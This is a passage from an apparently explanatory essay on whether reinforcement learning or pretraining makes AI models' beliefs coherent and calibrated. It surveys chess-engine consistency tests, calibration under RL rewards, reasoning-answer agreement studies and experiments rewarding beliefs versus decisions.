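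- In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
- Swapping the two players' pieces and turns should not change it either.
- When a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after that move.
- The rating should stay about the same after Leela plays the move it considers best.

The table gives the share of positions in which the ratings differed by more than a certain amount.

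| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Letting the engine examine eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

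If reward makes an agent coherent only where it needs to be, failures should be most common in positions that rarely come up in play. The results partly fit this prediction, since the rotated and reflected boards had the most failures, and these were artificial positions without pawns, which hardly ever occur in serious games. But this check also gave Leela more chances to fail, because it applied seven transformations to each board and counted the largest difference.

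The best-move check fits this argument less well. It compares consecutive positions from recorded games, where the pressure from reward should be strongest, but nearly a fifth of the ratings changed by more than 0.05. Some of that change is legitimate, because uncertainty shrinks as a game nears its end. The rest suggests that some contradictions remain even in the rewarded domain.

These results are several years old, and later work has qualified similar findings about another engine, Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues also found failures in Stockfish, as did Méndez and colleagues, who let the engine look only ten half-moves ahead. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failures that Méndez and colleagues reported, then repeated the tests with positions from real games and a search of 20 half-moves. Stockfish was much more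 consistent. For one of the symmetries, the failure rate was close to zero once the test allowed a difference of more than 0.3 of a pawn. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the failures always disappeared once the engine searched deeply enough.

Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish considers moves, which changes when the board is reflected. More search therefore removed contradictions without further training. They didn't retest Leela, so their results don't show how consistent its learned judgements are.

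Language models did far worse on a similar check in late 2025. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 chess positions without pawns and the same positions with the board rotated 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns' value of each other for only 10.6% of pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated positions illegal. Newer models have since replaced most of these six. The study didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether reward made the evaluations more or less consistent.

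Superhuman Go programs misjudge certain ring-shaped groups of stones that amateurs handle easily. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against opponents that exploit this weakness, and new opponents overcame all three. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against its equal may never explore such positions. This is evidence about accuracy rather than coherence, but it shows that the effect of reward can be narrow even after enormous amounts of training.

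### Context-bound heuristics

A broader version of the view holds that minds shaped by reinforcement consist of habits tied to particular contexts. DragonGod's *Contra "Strong Coherence"* defends it against the expectation that advanced AI will pursue a single fixed goal. The post draws on shard theory, Quintin Pope and TurnTrout's proposal that reinforcement strengthens influences on decisions, each active only in certain situations. On this account, an intelligent system carries out the computations that accompanied its past successes. The main evidence is that the behaviour of humans and other animals doesn't fit any simple, unchanging goal.

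The post is about goals and values, and its author labels it low-confidence speculation, but the same reasoning extends to beliefs. In the delivery agent, planning a route would activate a habit that treats the bridge as open, while answering a customer would activate one that treats it as closed. The agent doesn't have to check either habit against the other, and reinforcement strengthens each based on its own results.

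A commenter on the post accepts that decisions come from contextual influences but still expects agents to become more coherent. In the commenter's view, the influences within an agent would come to interfere less with one another, and the agent would tend to resolve contradictions it notices in matters it cares about, without having to adopt a single overall goal. This is the self-reform that Grace describes. Nothing prompts the delivery agent to do this unless it considers the plan and the message together.

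Another commenter thinks large pretrained models are already fairly coherent, in the sense that their behaviour in one context doesn't undermine their behaviour in another, because pretraining gives them such dense feedback on their predictions. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning, which uses a sparser reward and gives the model more freedom, would probably make the model's aims narrower and sharper without necessarily making its behaviour in different contexts fit together better.

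DragonGod asks for demonstrations that systems become more coherent as they train for longer, and the MuZero results don't provide one. If anything, the gap between the model's accuracy for familiar and unfamiliar actions seemed to become clearer with training, though He and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents' choices became more predictable.

### Whether varied tasks would be enough

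The natural reply is that developers can raise q by training an agent on planning, customer service, billing and emergency rerouting, and combining these tasks in the same episodes. The more varied the tasks, the more often the agent needs any two of its beliefs together.

Value equivalence gives this reply some mathematical support. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink as one adds policies and functions, and that it eventually contains nothing except the true model, provided the agent is able to represent that model. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, they consider m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others in its set. The number of independent ways in which a value-equivalent model's transition probabilities can still vary is then at most

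|S| × (|S||A| − mk).

In a small town with 10 states and 4 actions, the model's probabilities can vary in 360 ways before any requirement applies. With two policies and five functions, at most 300 of these remain. With four policies and ten functions, none remain, so the model has to be correct.

The proof also shows that adding a function is useful only if it isn't a combination of existing ones, since a combination rules out nothing new. If fuel use is proportional to distance, for example, an agent that already predicts remaining distance correctly gains nothing from having to predict remaining fuel. Similarly, a thousand more route-planning tasks would not change the delivery agent's messages about the bridge. The theorem of Richens and colleagues has a similar limit, since it constrains an agent only through the goals at which the agent is competent.

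Testing every combination of beliefs directly would take a great deal of training. An agent with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs. If each episode uses ten beliefs, it tests 45 pairs, so testing every pair once takes at least 11,100 episodes. With 100,000 beliefs, the minimum is about 111 million. The number is lower if we leave out pairs that can't conflict, which are most of them, because their subjects are unrelated, such as a bridge and a medicine. But some contradictions appear only when three or more beliefs are combined.

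The reply therefore depends on generalisation. Varied training would have to give the agent one record of the bridge that it uses for both planning and messaging, so that a correction made in one context carries over to the other. This is plausible, because separate records take up capacity and each needs its own corrections. But on the combined tasks, a shared record would have to earn more reward than the workaround of looking up the route only when a customer asks about it. Researchers could test this by training an agent on tasks that combine some pairs of beliefs and then examining pairs that never appeared in the same episode, as transfer tests on language models try to do.

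Beliefs can also come to agree when q = 0 if the reward scores each of them for accuracy, because accurate beliefs are always coherent. Suppose the delivery service penalised the agent for telling customers anything false. The message about the bridge would then reduce the reward in its own episodes, and training would correct it whether or not those episodes involved planning. The view is therefore most convincing for beliefs whose truth doesn't affect the reward. For an agent that maintains servers or delivers parcels, these include most of what it could say about history, medicine or law.

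## The argument that pretraining shapes beliefs more directly than reward

An agent trained by reward to make deliveries can hold contradictory opinions about medicine because no delivery depends on them. Pretraining text covers medicine, history, law and nearly everything else. The case for pretraining rests on this breadth and on the fact that the pretraining loss scores the model's probabilities themselves, not only the choices they lead to.

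### Scoring a probability and scoring a choice

Suppose 60% of the ships from a port arrive late, and a model is learning to predict shipping records that end in "late" or "on time". The pretraining loss for each record's ending is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual ending. A model that always gives "late" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98. A model that always gives it 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the probability from 0.9 towards 0.6.

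If an agent uses the same probability to place an even-money bet, it bets on "late" whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.6, and wins 60% of the time. Both probabilities lead to the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't correct the 0.9.

Rewarding a model only for correct predictions can make its probabilities less accurate. *SanSi* (2026), which presents a model for choosing among fixed options, describes such a reward as one that "trains the answer, not the probability". Language models usually pick their answers at random according to their probabilities. If "late" is correct 60% of the time, and a model answers "late" with probability p and earns 1 for a correct prediction, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model towards answering "late" every time.

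### Why contradictory probabilities lose

The logarithmic loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule that penalises incoherence whatever the truth turns out to be. If a model gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, its Brier score is 0.52 and its logarithmic loss is 1.43 nats, whether A is true or false. If it gave 0.5 to each, the scores would be lower in both cases, at 0.50 and 1.39.

We can see why by plotting the probability of A on one axis and the probability of not-A on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. Moving an incoherent pair to the nearest point on this line brings it closer to both ends. If the pair sums to s, its squared error falls by (s − 1)²/2 whether or not A is true, which is 0.02 when s is 1.2.

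This guarantee holds only when a single fact settles both questions. In pretraining, different authors often address the questions in separate texts, and the model predicts what each author will write. Suppose 60% of the engineers who write about a bridge call it safe, and 60% of the residents call it unsafe. A model that predicts both groups well gives a probability of 0.6 to "safe" in an engineer's text and 0.6 to "unsafe" in a resident's. The engineer can write "safe" and the resident "unsafe", so the predictions don't conflict. Their expected squared errors are 0.24 each, or 0.48 in total, and changing both probabilities to 0.5 would raise the total to 0.50. Pretraining therefore favours a pair of probabilities that would be incoherent as beliefs about the bridge. Hofweber and colleagues raise the same difficulty about purely pretrained models.

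Pretraining can still make beliefs agree in other ways. An author who has called the bridge safe seldom calls it unsafe two paragraphs later, so predicting the text requires keeping track of its earlier claims. If many authors accurately report the year the bridge opened, a wrong belief about the year raises the loss on all of their texts. A network with limited capacity may also do best by storing one description of the bridge and adjusting it for each kind of author. But none of this ensures that the model gives its best estimate of the truth when a user asks for it.

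### How prediction leads to calibration

Pretrained models are often calibrated about whole answers, although the training loss is computed one token at a time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

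Suppose that on questions where this share is 70%, the largest group is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by giving that group less probability whenever its share is 70%. With only two possible answers, this would save about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume, with support from weaker theorems, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. They expect this adjustment to be easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, which answers it is likely to give.

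The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The pretrained and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a related version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

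DPO is not agentic training, and reward isn't the only thing that affects calibration. Pretrained models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Comparing a pretrained model that answers immediately with an RL-trained model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of reasoning and reward. This kind of calibration also isn't evidence of coherence, because the shares of the different answers to one question add up to 1 by definition.

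### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Following one model through training gives a cleaner comparison. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On competition problems, the model's average confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but a measure of how far confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

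Ma and colleagues attribute this to the reward. They claim that, unless training also encourages variety, the most accurate policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, since a policy that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. But when the model is unsure which answer is correct, the reward does favour always giving the most likely one, as in the shipping example.

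In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence as a number. They trained one version of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary reward for correct answers and another with a reward that also included a Brier score for the stated confidence. The training task required models to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

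| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL reduced the calibration error on the training task and increased it on other tasks. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the pretrained model's average confidence was about 93% on both sets of tasks, and ordinary RL raised it to about 100% on both. Calibration improved on the training task only because the model got many more answers right.

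The pretrained model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, even though Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models' answer frequencies were well calibrated. Both results can hold because pretraining scores the probability of each next word but seldom compares a phrase such as "I am 70% sure" with whether the writer was right. Pretraining therefore shapes what a model is likely to answer much more directly than the confidence it reports.

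RL can also change which questions a model attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that models with stronger RL training answer many more factual questions that they could have declined. It therefore compares two models' calibration only on questions that both attempted.

### Rewards that score probabilities

The version with the Brier score shows that RL doesn't have to make models overconfident. Its reward is

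R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The logarithmic loss used in pretraining would not work in place of the squared term, because it could reward a wrong answer more than one that is probably right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, even if the model stated the correct confidence, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0 if the model stated a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues note that scoring rules with no upper limit on the penalty can have this problem.

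*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that the reward with the Brier score is equivalent to scoring a decision at every threshold t between 0 and 1. At each threshold, the model answers if its confidence is at least t and abstains otherwise. A correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Summing over all thresholds and doubling the total gives the original reward. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right but states 90%. It then answers at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, where it should abstain, which lowers its expected reward by 0.09. If the only threshold were 0.5, the overconfidence would not lower its expected reward.

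Rewards can put the same kind of pressure on a probability as prediction does, which is a serious objection to the claim that prediction is inherently more direct. But the stakes have to vary across the whole range, just as the choices have to vary in Nayebi's result about lotteries. Most tasks don't vary the stakes this much, so developers usually have to add a scoring rule.

*SanSi* achieves this effect by subtracting the model's probability for its chosen option from the reward. In the shipping example, a model that gives 0.9 to "late" earns an average of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for that answer and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for "on time". Training shifts probability towards "on time" until both averages are zero, when the model gives 0.6 to "late" and 0.4 to "on time". In three training runs, RL with this reward was about 71.7% accurate, compared with 71.3 to 72.6% for supervised training, and its calibration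 error was slightly lower each time. The choice of score therefore seems to matter more here than whether the training is supervised or uses RL.

Supervised training has a practical advantage over RL when the right answer is known. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that it reaches the same optimum as RL without the noise from sampling answers. RL is more useful when only the result of the chosen action is visible, as is often the case for an agent.

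Studies disagree about whether adding a scoring rule reduces accuracy. In the table above, accuracy on the training task fell by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss on competition mathematics with the same reward. They avoided it by rewarding the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. A separately trained confidence statement may not guide the model's actions, so experiments that reward beliefs or decisions separately are useful.

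Damani and colleagues also tested coherence by sampling several answers to the same question and adding up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. If a model gives three different answers and reports near-certainty in each, the total is close to 3. For the model trained with the Brier reward, totals clustered around 1 on the training task. On other tasks, totals for both RL-trained models exceeded 1, though the Brier-trained model came closer. The reward scored each answer separately, so the improvement in coherence was a by-product of more accurate confidence. This supports the argument that scoring probabilities makes them more coherent, but the scoring here happened during RL.

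*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct attempts for agreeing with other attempts at the same question, and wrong attempts for disagreeing with them.

### Whether reasoning agrees with answers

Some studies compare models before and after RL by checking whether the text they write contradicts itself. In the largest of these, *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, for a different answer from the one it had originally given. To pass, the model's reasoning and answer had to point to the same conclusion in both the original and new outputs, unless the text explained the change of mind. The flawed argument also had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

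The researchers ran the test on public versions of two models from different stages of training. The table gives the share of cases each version passed and, in brackets, the share of all cases that were suitable for the test.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
| SFT | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
| RL without SFT | 58.7% (54%) | not available |
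| SFT, then RL | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

Adding RL after SFT lowered the pass rate by 13.7 percentage points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo, with similar shares of suitable cases. Han and colleagues suggest this is because SFT scores the whole text, including the reasoning, while current rewards mostly score the format and the final answer. Their explanation fits the argument that prediction shapes beliefs more directly than reward, but it doesn't explain why RL without SFT made almost no difference to MiMo.

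The researchers also scored the outputs of four related models using a reward for reasoning steps from Open-R1, a public project to reproduce the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Inconsistent outputs had a higher average reward (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63), although consistent outputs scored higher for two of the four models. This reward, at least, would not have corrected the inconsistency.

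The test measures whether a model's answer agrees with the written reasoning before it, rather than whether its probabilities agree with one another. A model that points out the planted mistake and returns to its original conclusion fails under the formal definition, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. RL could therefore lower the score by making a model better at recovering from bad arguments. But most failures across the 12 models in the main test came from unexplained mismatches after the insertion, so such recoveries probably don't account for most of them.

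RL made written reasoning more consistent in another study. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used GRPO to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A language model then checked the steps of each solution for logical errors. The paper reports fewer errors after RL, especially on problems that only the RL-trained model solved. This check measures whether the steps within one solution agree, and a solution can pass it and still be wrong, for instance if it reasons correctly from a misreading of the question. The result supports the view that rewarding final answers can also make the intermediate steps more consistent, at least for a very small model on the kind of task it trained on.

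A chess experiment suggests that the outcome of RL depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) used SFT to teach chess to a 7-billion-parameter model. One version learned to name the best move immediately. Another learned to write out the best sequence of four to six half-moves and evaluate the result. Both then went through RL on the same tasks, with rewards based on a chess engine's judgements.

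The two versions ended up about equally strong. But the version that had learned single moves often chose a good move that had little to do with the reasoning it had just written, while the other version's moves mostly still followed from its reasoning. A separate language model judged whether the moves matched the reasoning. This kind of match is close to agreement between belief and action if the written reasoning expresses what the model believes.

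Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that learning move sequences taught the model how moves change the board. The other version may have been good at choosing moves but poor at explaining them. Either way, rewarding good moves did not make the reasoning match them, and earlier training to predict whole sequences apparently helped. This supports the case for prediction, but the evidence comes from SFT rather than pretraining, and from only one starting model. RL also reduced false statements in the reasoning, even though the reward didn't score them.

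Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested whether a model's separate beliefs agree. If a model accepted that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, they checked whether it also accepted that blackbirds have wings. The pretrained Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version performed equally well. This test measures coherence among beliefs held at the same time, so it is closer to the main question than tests of whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answers. But instruction tuning isn't agentic RL, and both models are now old.

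### Whether RL mainly amplifies what pretraining learned

Another argument for pretraining is that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Much of the debate follows *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. As *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the finding, RL-trained models do better when k is small, but the models they started from often catch up when k is large.

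Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only the first.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) proposes an explanation based on controlled experiments: RL selects whichever of the model's existing reasoning strategies suits each problem, so a strategy becomes more common if the training problems favour it.

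*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RL keeps a model within its original range because the model learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, and that training on problems in a suitable order can extend this range.

Other evidence suggests that RL does more than amplify. Leela became superhuman at chess without pretraining on text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning, and then with RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL amplified correct moves that the models already tended to choose, but on hard puzzles it brought out correct moves that they had almost never chosen.

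*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites work in which RL produced habits the original model lacked, such as checking results and backtracking, but it treats the question of whether RL adds new abilities as unresolved. Pass@k can't easily resolve it, because a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. A model with a 1% chance of guessing an answer gets it right at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* also warns against treating pass@k as a perfect measure of what a model can already do.

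Even if RL only amplified existing behaviour, it could still make a model more coherent. Suppose a pretrained model checks its earlier assumptions in 2% of server repairs, and RL raises this to 90%. The behaviour came from pretraining, but the model now contradicts itself less often. Coherence depends on what a model usually does, so the pretrained model isn't equally coherent just because it occasionally checks its assumptions.

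Pretraining also affects how well RL works. Shen and colleagues found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after a given amount of RL, and that models pretrained on more text improved faster under RL. They saw the same pattern when they trained a billion-parameter model on mathematics. If coherence follows this pattern, which the study didn't test, lower pretraining loss would make later training for coherence more effective.

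## Whether rewarding decisions improves the beliefs behind them

An agent can make better decisions without correcting its beliefs, as the repair agent does when it lists the directory before every use of a file. The long-task argument assumes that beliefs improve along with decisions. To test this assumption, researchers need tasks in which they can calculate the probability a model should assign. They can then reward its decisions and check whether its beliefs move closer to that probability. Two studies from 2026 do this, and another uses a rougher measure of belief in games of twenty questions.

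### Two sources of a bad decision

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, separates the loss due to a wrong belief from the loss due to acting badly on a belief. Suppose a model must decide whether to issue a hail warning. A false alarm carries a loss of 3, missed hail carries a loss of 7, and the evidence supports a 0.4 probability of hail. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 from staying silent, so the model should warn. If it believes the probability is 0.2, it expects to lose 2.4 by warning and 1.4 by staying silent, so silence is the better choice given its belief.

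Let L(a, p) be the expected cost of action a when the probability of hail is p. The correct posterior is p\*, and a\* is the best action given p\*. The model states the probability p̂, for which the best action would be a(p̂), and actually takes the action â. Then:

- total regret = L(â, p\*) − L(a\*, p\*)
- belief loss = L(a(p̂), p\*) − L(a\*, p\*)
- optimization residual = L(â, p\*) − L(a(p̂), p\*)

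The belief loss and the residual add up to the total regret. In the hail example, the belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If the model stays silent, the residual is 0 and the total regret is 1. If it warns anyway, the residual is −1 and the total regret is 0, because it made the right decision despite its belief. A model that states a probability of 0.45 and stays silent has no belief loss and a residual of 1. The researchers divide each figure by the largest regret possible with those costs, which is 7 here, so a regret of 1 becomes 0.14.

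A wrong belief causes no belief loss when it leads to the same action as the right one. Sun and colleagues therefore used nine pairs of costs, which set the probability above which a model should act at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. They also measured the squared error of the stated probabilities.

### Rewarding beliefs, decisions or both

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three tasks. In a synthetic task, the model saw a table of 300 past cases with five yes-or-no features and had to judge a new case. The other two tasks involved forecasting hail from short weather descriptions and judging from a clinical note whether a patient had a respiratory infection. A known probability model lay behind each task, so the researchers could calculate p\* exactly. They compared four rewards:

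- The belief reward was 1 − (p̂ − p\*)², and the model made no decisions.
- The decision reward was 1 minus the normalized total regret, and the model didn't have to state a probability.
- The mixed reward used the belief reward on half of the examples and the decision reward on the other half.
- The sequential reward scored a stated probability first. The model then chose an action in the same conversation and earned more the better the action fitted the probability it had just stated.

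The decision reward is more informative than the rewards most agents receive, because it scores a warning by whether the evidence justified it. The model isn't penalized when it gives a justified warning and no hail falls.

The table shows how much each reward changed the results of the untrained model, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers are improvements. The researchers measured total regret in two ways, by asking for the decision in a separate conversation and by asking for it just after the model stated its belief.

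| Task and reward | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversation | Total regret, after stating belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, belief | −0.045 ± 0.012 | −0.031 ± 0.010 | −0.046 ± 0.011 |
| Synthetic, decision | −0.013 ± 0.012 | −0.015 ± 0.010 | −0.010 ± 0.012 |
| Synthetic, mixed | −0.048 ± 0.012 | −0.042 ± 0.010 | −0.042 ± 0.011 |
| Synthetic, sequential | −0.046 ± 0.012 | −0.041 ± 0.011 | −0.046 ± 0.011 |
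| Weather, belief | −0.125 ± 0.014 | −0.024 ± 0.010 | −0.111 ± 0.015 |
| Weather, decision | −0.020 ± 0.006 | −0.184 ± 0.019 | −0.032 ± 0.007 |
| Weather, mixed | −0.136 ± 0.017 | −0.159 ± 0.019 | −0.123 ± 0.015 |
| Weather, sequential | −0.136 ± 0.017 | −0.008 ± 0.006 | −0.122 ± 0.016 |
| Clinical, belief | −0.079 ± 0.013 | −0.025 ± 0.017 | −0.037 ± 0.015 |
| Clinical, decision | −0.035 ± 0.010 | −0.180 ± 0.023 | −0.073 ± 0.013 |
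| Clinical, mixed | −0.069 ± 0.013 | −0.153 ± 0.023 | −0.089 ± 0.014 |
| Clinical, sequential | −0.076 ± 0.012 | −0.042 ± 0.014 | −0.114 ± 0.015 |

On the weather and clinical tasks, the decision reward improved separate decisions more than any other reward did. It also reduced belief loss, but by only 16% as much as the belief reward did on the weather task and 44% as much on the clinical task. The synthetic task is less informative because the decision reward had little effect on either beliefs or decisions there.

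Better beliefs didn't reliably produce better decisions either. On the weather task, the belief reward reduced belief loss by 0.125, but total regret in separate conversations fell by only 0.024. The model stated better probabilities but made little use of them unless it had just written one down. The sequential reward had an even narrower effect, reducing regret by 0.122 when the model stated its belief first but by only 0.008 when it didn't. In separate conversations, the share of actions that fitted the stated belief fell by 33 percentage points.

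The mixed reward was the most robust, improving beliefs and decisions on every task in both formats, but it didn't always make them agree more. On the weather task, both became more accurate, but the share of separate decisions that fitted the stated belief barely changed (−0.2 points, ± 4.5).

The results were similar for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The decision reward reduced total regret in separate conversations by 0.075 on the synthetic task, 0.126 on the weather task and 0.137 on the clinical task. Belief loss changed by +0.005 (± 0.016), −0.002 (± 0.005) and −0.022 (± 0.011), respectively. The clinical improvement was at least as large as the belief reward's (−0.015 ± 0.010), so rewarding beliefs isn't always the better way to improve them. Llama's belief-reward result on the weather task looks unreliable, because the paper gives a fall in belief loss of 0.466 in one format and 0.053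 in the other, although the question about belief was the same in both.

### Shortcuts and unreported beliefs

Sun and colleagues suggest that the decision reward may teach the model a shortcut, going straight from the evidence and the costs to an action without forming a probability it could report. For hail, the shortcut might be to warn whenever the air over the mountains is unstable, unless false alarms are expensive. Such a rule can work well without helping the model say how likely hail is.

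The researchers' main evidence for a shortcut is that the benefit of the decision reward on the weather task shrank from 0.184 to 0.032 when the model had to state its belief first. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the untrained model already made better decisions in that format, which left less room for improvement. A more direct sign of a shortcut is that Qwen's separate weather decisions fitted its stated beliefs 12 percentage points less often after training, even though the decisions were much better.

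The decision reward could also help by teaching a model to apply costs correctly to its beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves. If so, the model's actions should fit its beliefs more often after training. Qwen's did on the clinical task, by 18 points. Llama showed the reverse pattern, as its actions fit its beliefs more often on the weather task, by 10 points, but less often on the clinical task, by 6.5 points. Neither explanation fits every case.

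A test on GPT-5.5 examines whether mismatches between the model's decisions and its stated beliefs come from misapplying the costs or from acting on different beliefs. When the model reasoned before answering, 98.4% of its separate decisions fitted its stated beliefs. This rose to 100% when the researchers gave it those probabilities and withheld the evidence, so it could apply the costs correctly, and the few mismatches probably came from acting on a slightly different belief. Without reasoning, the figure was 87.0% for separate decisions and barely higher, at 87.7%, when the model received the probabilities, which suggests it had trouble applying the costs. The researchers didn't run this test on the models they trained.

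A third possibility is that the decision reward improves a belief inside the model that its stated probabilities don't reflect. One result supports this. Training on yes-or-no clinical decisions also reduced total regret on a version of the task that let the models defer when the probability of infection was in a middle range. Regret fell by 0.123 (± 0.019) for Qwen and 0.072 (± 0.016) for Llama. Choosing when to defer requires some sense of how likely an infection is, beyond whether its probability passes a single threshold.

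The paper also reports that its results carry over to costs the models hadn't seen in training. That test shows little about the decision reward, because it used the synthetic task, where the reward produced no clear improvement at either the familiar thresholds or the new ones.

### Teaching an agent to wait for evidence

Sun and colleagues studied single decisions. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained agents that gather evidence over many turns and decide when to answer.

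In one of their games, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. On each turn, the agent can lift a cup or end the game by naming one. Suppose the agent has lifted cup 1 and found a green cylinder, then lifted cup 3 and found nothing. The posterior is 1/2 each for cups 2 and 4. Naming cup 4 would be right half the time, while lifting either cup would reveal where the red cylinder is but use a turn.

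Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still considers possible, for example "Possible: cups 2, 4". Untrained models often wrote such a line and then named one cup anyway. An outcome reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from an answer based on evidence. Scoring the list by the fraction of its answers that are correct doesn't necessarily give the agent a reason to admit that it is unsure. If both cups are equally likely, "cups 2, 4" would score 1/2, and "cup 4" would score either 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2.

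The researchers' method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), scores each action against the evidence. The simulator knows the rules of the game, so it can calculate the exact posterior b after every observation. A program called the teacher looks ahead from b and gives each possible action u a probability π\*(u | b). The agent's reward for the turn is

log π\*(u | b).

With cups 2 and 4 remaining, lifting either one earns about 0. Naming either one earns −7.42, even if the cylinder is under it, because the teacher would name it only about 0.06% of the time. The reward doesn't depend on the belief line, but the agent writes that line in the same turn as the action, and training makes the whole turn more or less likely.

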